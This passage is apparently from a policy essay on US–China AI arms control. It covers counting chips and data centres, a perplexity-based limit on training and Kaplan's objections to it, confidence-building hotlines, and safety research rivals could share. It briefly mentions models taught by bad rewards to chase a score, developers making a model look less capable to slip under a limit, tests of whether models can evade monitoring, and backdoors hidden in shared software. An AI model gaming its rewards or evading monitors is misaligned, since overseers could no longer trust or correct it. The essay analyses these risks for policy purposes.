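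Private ownership may be the least serious of these obstacles. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about export controls, and the company withdrew its most advanced models. A government that can do this can make companies obey a treaty. Knowing what the companies are doing is harder, because the experts and the records are in the laboratories.

AI's many civilian uses are a deeper problem. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that this alone does not prevent arms control. In their account, the chances of agreement depend on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine the technology closely to catch cheating, and if it is in wide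 use, close inspection exposes many other secrets. Either problem alone may be manageable. Inspectors can examine a few uranium plants in detail without seeing much else, and they can recognise a battleship without going aboard. Agreement is least likely when a technology has both problems.

AI has both. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help design a protein in the evening. An inspector would find the same chips and the same weights each time. (They used an AI model, Claude, to write most of that part of their article.)

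### Counting chips, data centres and training runs

In 1972 the superpowers limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. Negotiators on AI would also have to choose something they could count.

| | What outsiders could count | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | Silos and submarines | Warheads inside each missile |
| Chips | Sales by the few leading makers, and stocks at declared sites | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is computing |
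| Data centres | Large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling | Whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers |
| Training runs | The amount of computing, if the developer opens its records | What the model can do, and where copies of it are |

Like a missile silo, a large data centre takes a long time to build, and satellites can photograph it. But observers can infer little from its size about the models inside. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and averages 40% of that speed. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days, or 10,000 chips about 290 days. A state willing to wait could therefore cheat with a much smaller data centre. If better methods cut the number of calculations to a tenth, 10,000 chips could finish in about 29 days.

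A limit on the size of training runs would have a similar weakness. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI developers, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer (*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*). A limit at that level would have missed most of those models.

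Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips, compare power use with the owner's records and ask to see logs of large training runs. They might also test a finished model, but the test would show only what the model did that day, and the developer could train it further after they left. They could not confirm that a banned model no longer existed. American officers who watched a Soviet missile explode knew it was gone, but a developer who deletes a model in front of inspectors may have a copy elsewhere.

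Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, attribute the difficulty to a lack of anything to measure. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons coming through its canister. Researchers who study the insides of AI models have no comparable measurement that other experts would accept as proof that a model is dangerous or safe.

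The missile inspectors also needed a measurement that revealed little beyond what they were checking, since an inspection that exposes too much can be worse than none. An AI equivalent might be a device on each chip that recorded how much computation the chip had done without revealing the model's weights. Both governments would have to trust the device, and each might suspect the other of hiding a way to spy through it.

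### A limit based on perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* measuring the models themselves. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measures, and would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated goal.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the actual next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The log-perplexity is the average loss over all tokens, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the right token, and 0.76 to about 47%.

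GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. An OpenAI model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more abilities that nobody can foresee to appear at around 0.70 to 0.68. He likes the measure because it tracks general progress even when developers do not know which abilities to test for.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. IT之家 gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general ability.

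| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances made after pretraining. Kaplan also warned that a limit could make things worse, because developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing what people want. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar mistake when they limited launchers in 1972 and then put more warheads on each missile.

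Developers could also cheat by making a model look less advanced than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose a model's true average loss is 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of only about 1 in 22,000 to tokens that make up 1% of the test. Its loss on those tokens rises to 10, and its average loss rises to 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 10, or about 0.79. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and that it could form part of a larger system.

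Comparing companies would be difficult too. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which it is unlikely to give to competitors. The companies could use a public text instead, but models might train on it. To keep the text secret, they would need someone they all trusted to hold it and run the test.

Under Kaplan's proposal, developers would measure what models can do after all their training, test whether the models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and developers would wait for a time before using a new model to build its successor. American companies might accept these checks from each other. Agreeing on them would be much harder for the United States and China, because a resident auditor would be close to the secrets each country most wants to keep.

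### Talking before limiting

In a November 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Lonergan thinks the United States and China should concentrate on confidence-building measures. Limits on AI are difficult to check, and governments are reluctant to accept them because they do not yet know how much military advantage AI will give them. But neither country wants an accidental war. Lonergan reports that in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran, a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries.

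The United States and Russia have also adapted Cold War channels to new technology. In 2013 they extended the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to computer incidents. In October 2016 President Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election. But Lonergan warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, American and Chinese experts suggest what the two governments might discuss first. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, both governments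 could use the same words while allowing machines different amounts of freedom. Bessent's three descriptions of the Shenzhen understanding show how easily that could happen.

These proposals would require less of each country than a limit on building AI. Their main weakness is that compliance with a rule about who starts a cyberattack is hard to check afterwards. MacCarthy and Schonander would put off red lines until technical experts from the two governments have met regularly and built up some trust.

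### Safety research that rivals could share

Scientists could start on some of the technical problems before their governments agree on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which research the two countries could safely do together. It considers four risks: joint work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

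Some safety research carries these risks. Training a model on human feedback makes it more useful as well as better behaved, so a partner could gain a stronger model. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon involves secret knowledge about weapons. A partner that helps build shared software could hide a backdoor in it.

Bucknall and colleagues judge two areas more suitable: methods of verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for testing a model. This work need not make models more capable. Experts can exchange written procedures without showing each other their models, much as an American official could describe the idea of a nuclear lock in a 1962 speech. Verification methods are harder to share because they involve working equipment and software. But if both countries help design a method, each has less reason to suspect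 that the other has rigged it.

The researchers did not assess how useful each kind of cooperation would be, so the safest topics may not be the most useful. They cite the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988 as a precedent. Those took place two years before the Senate approved the treaty concerned.
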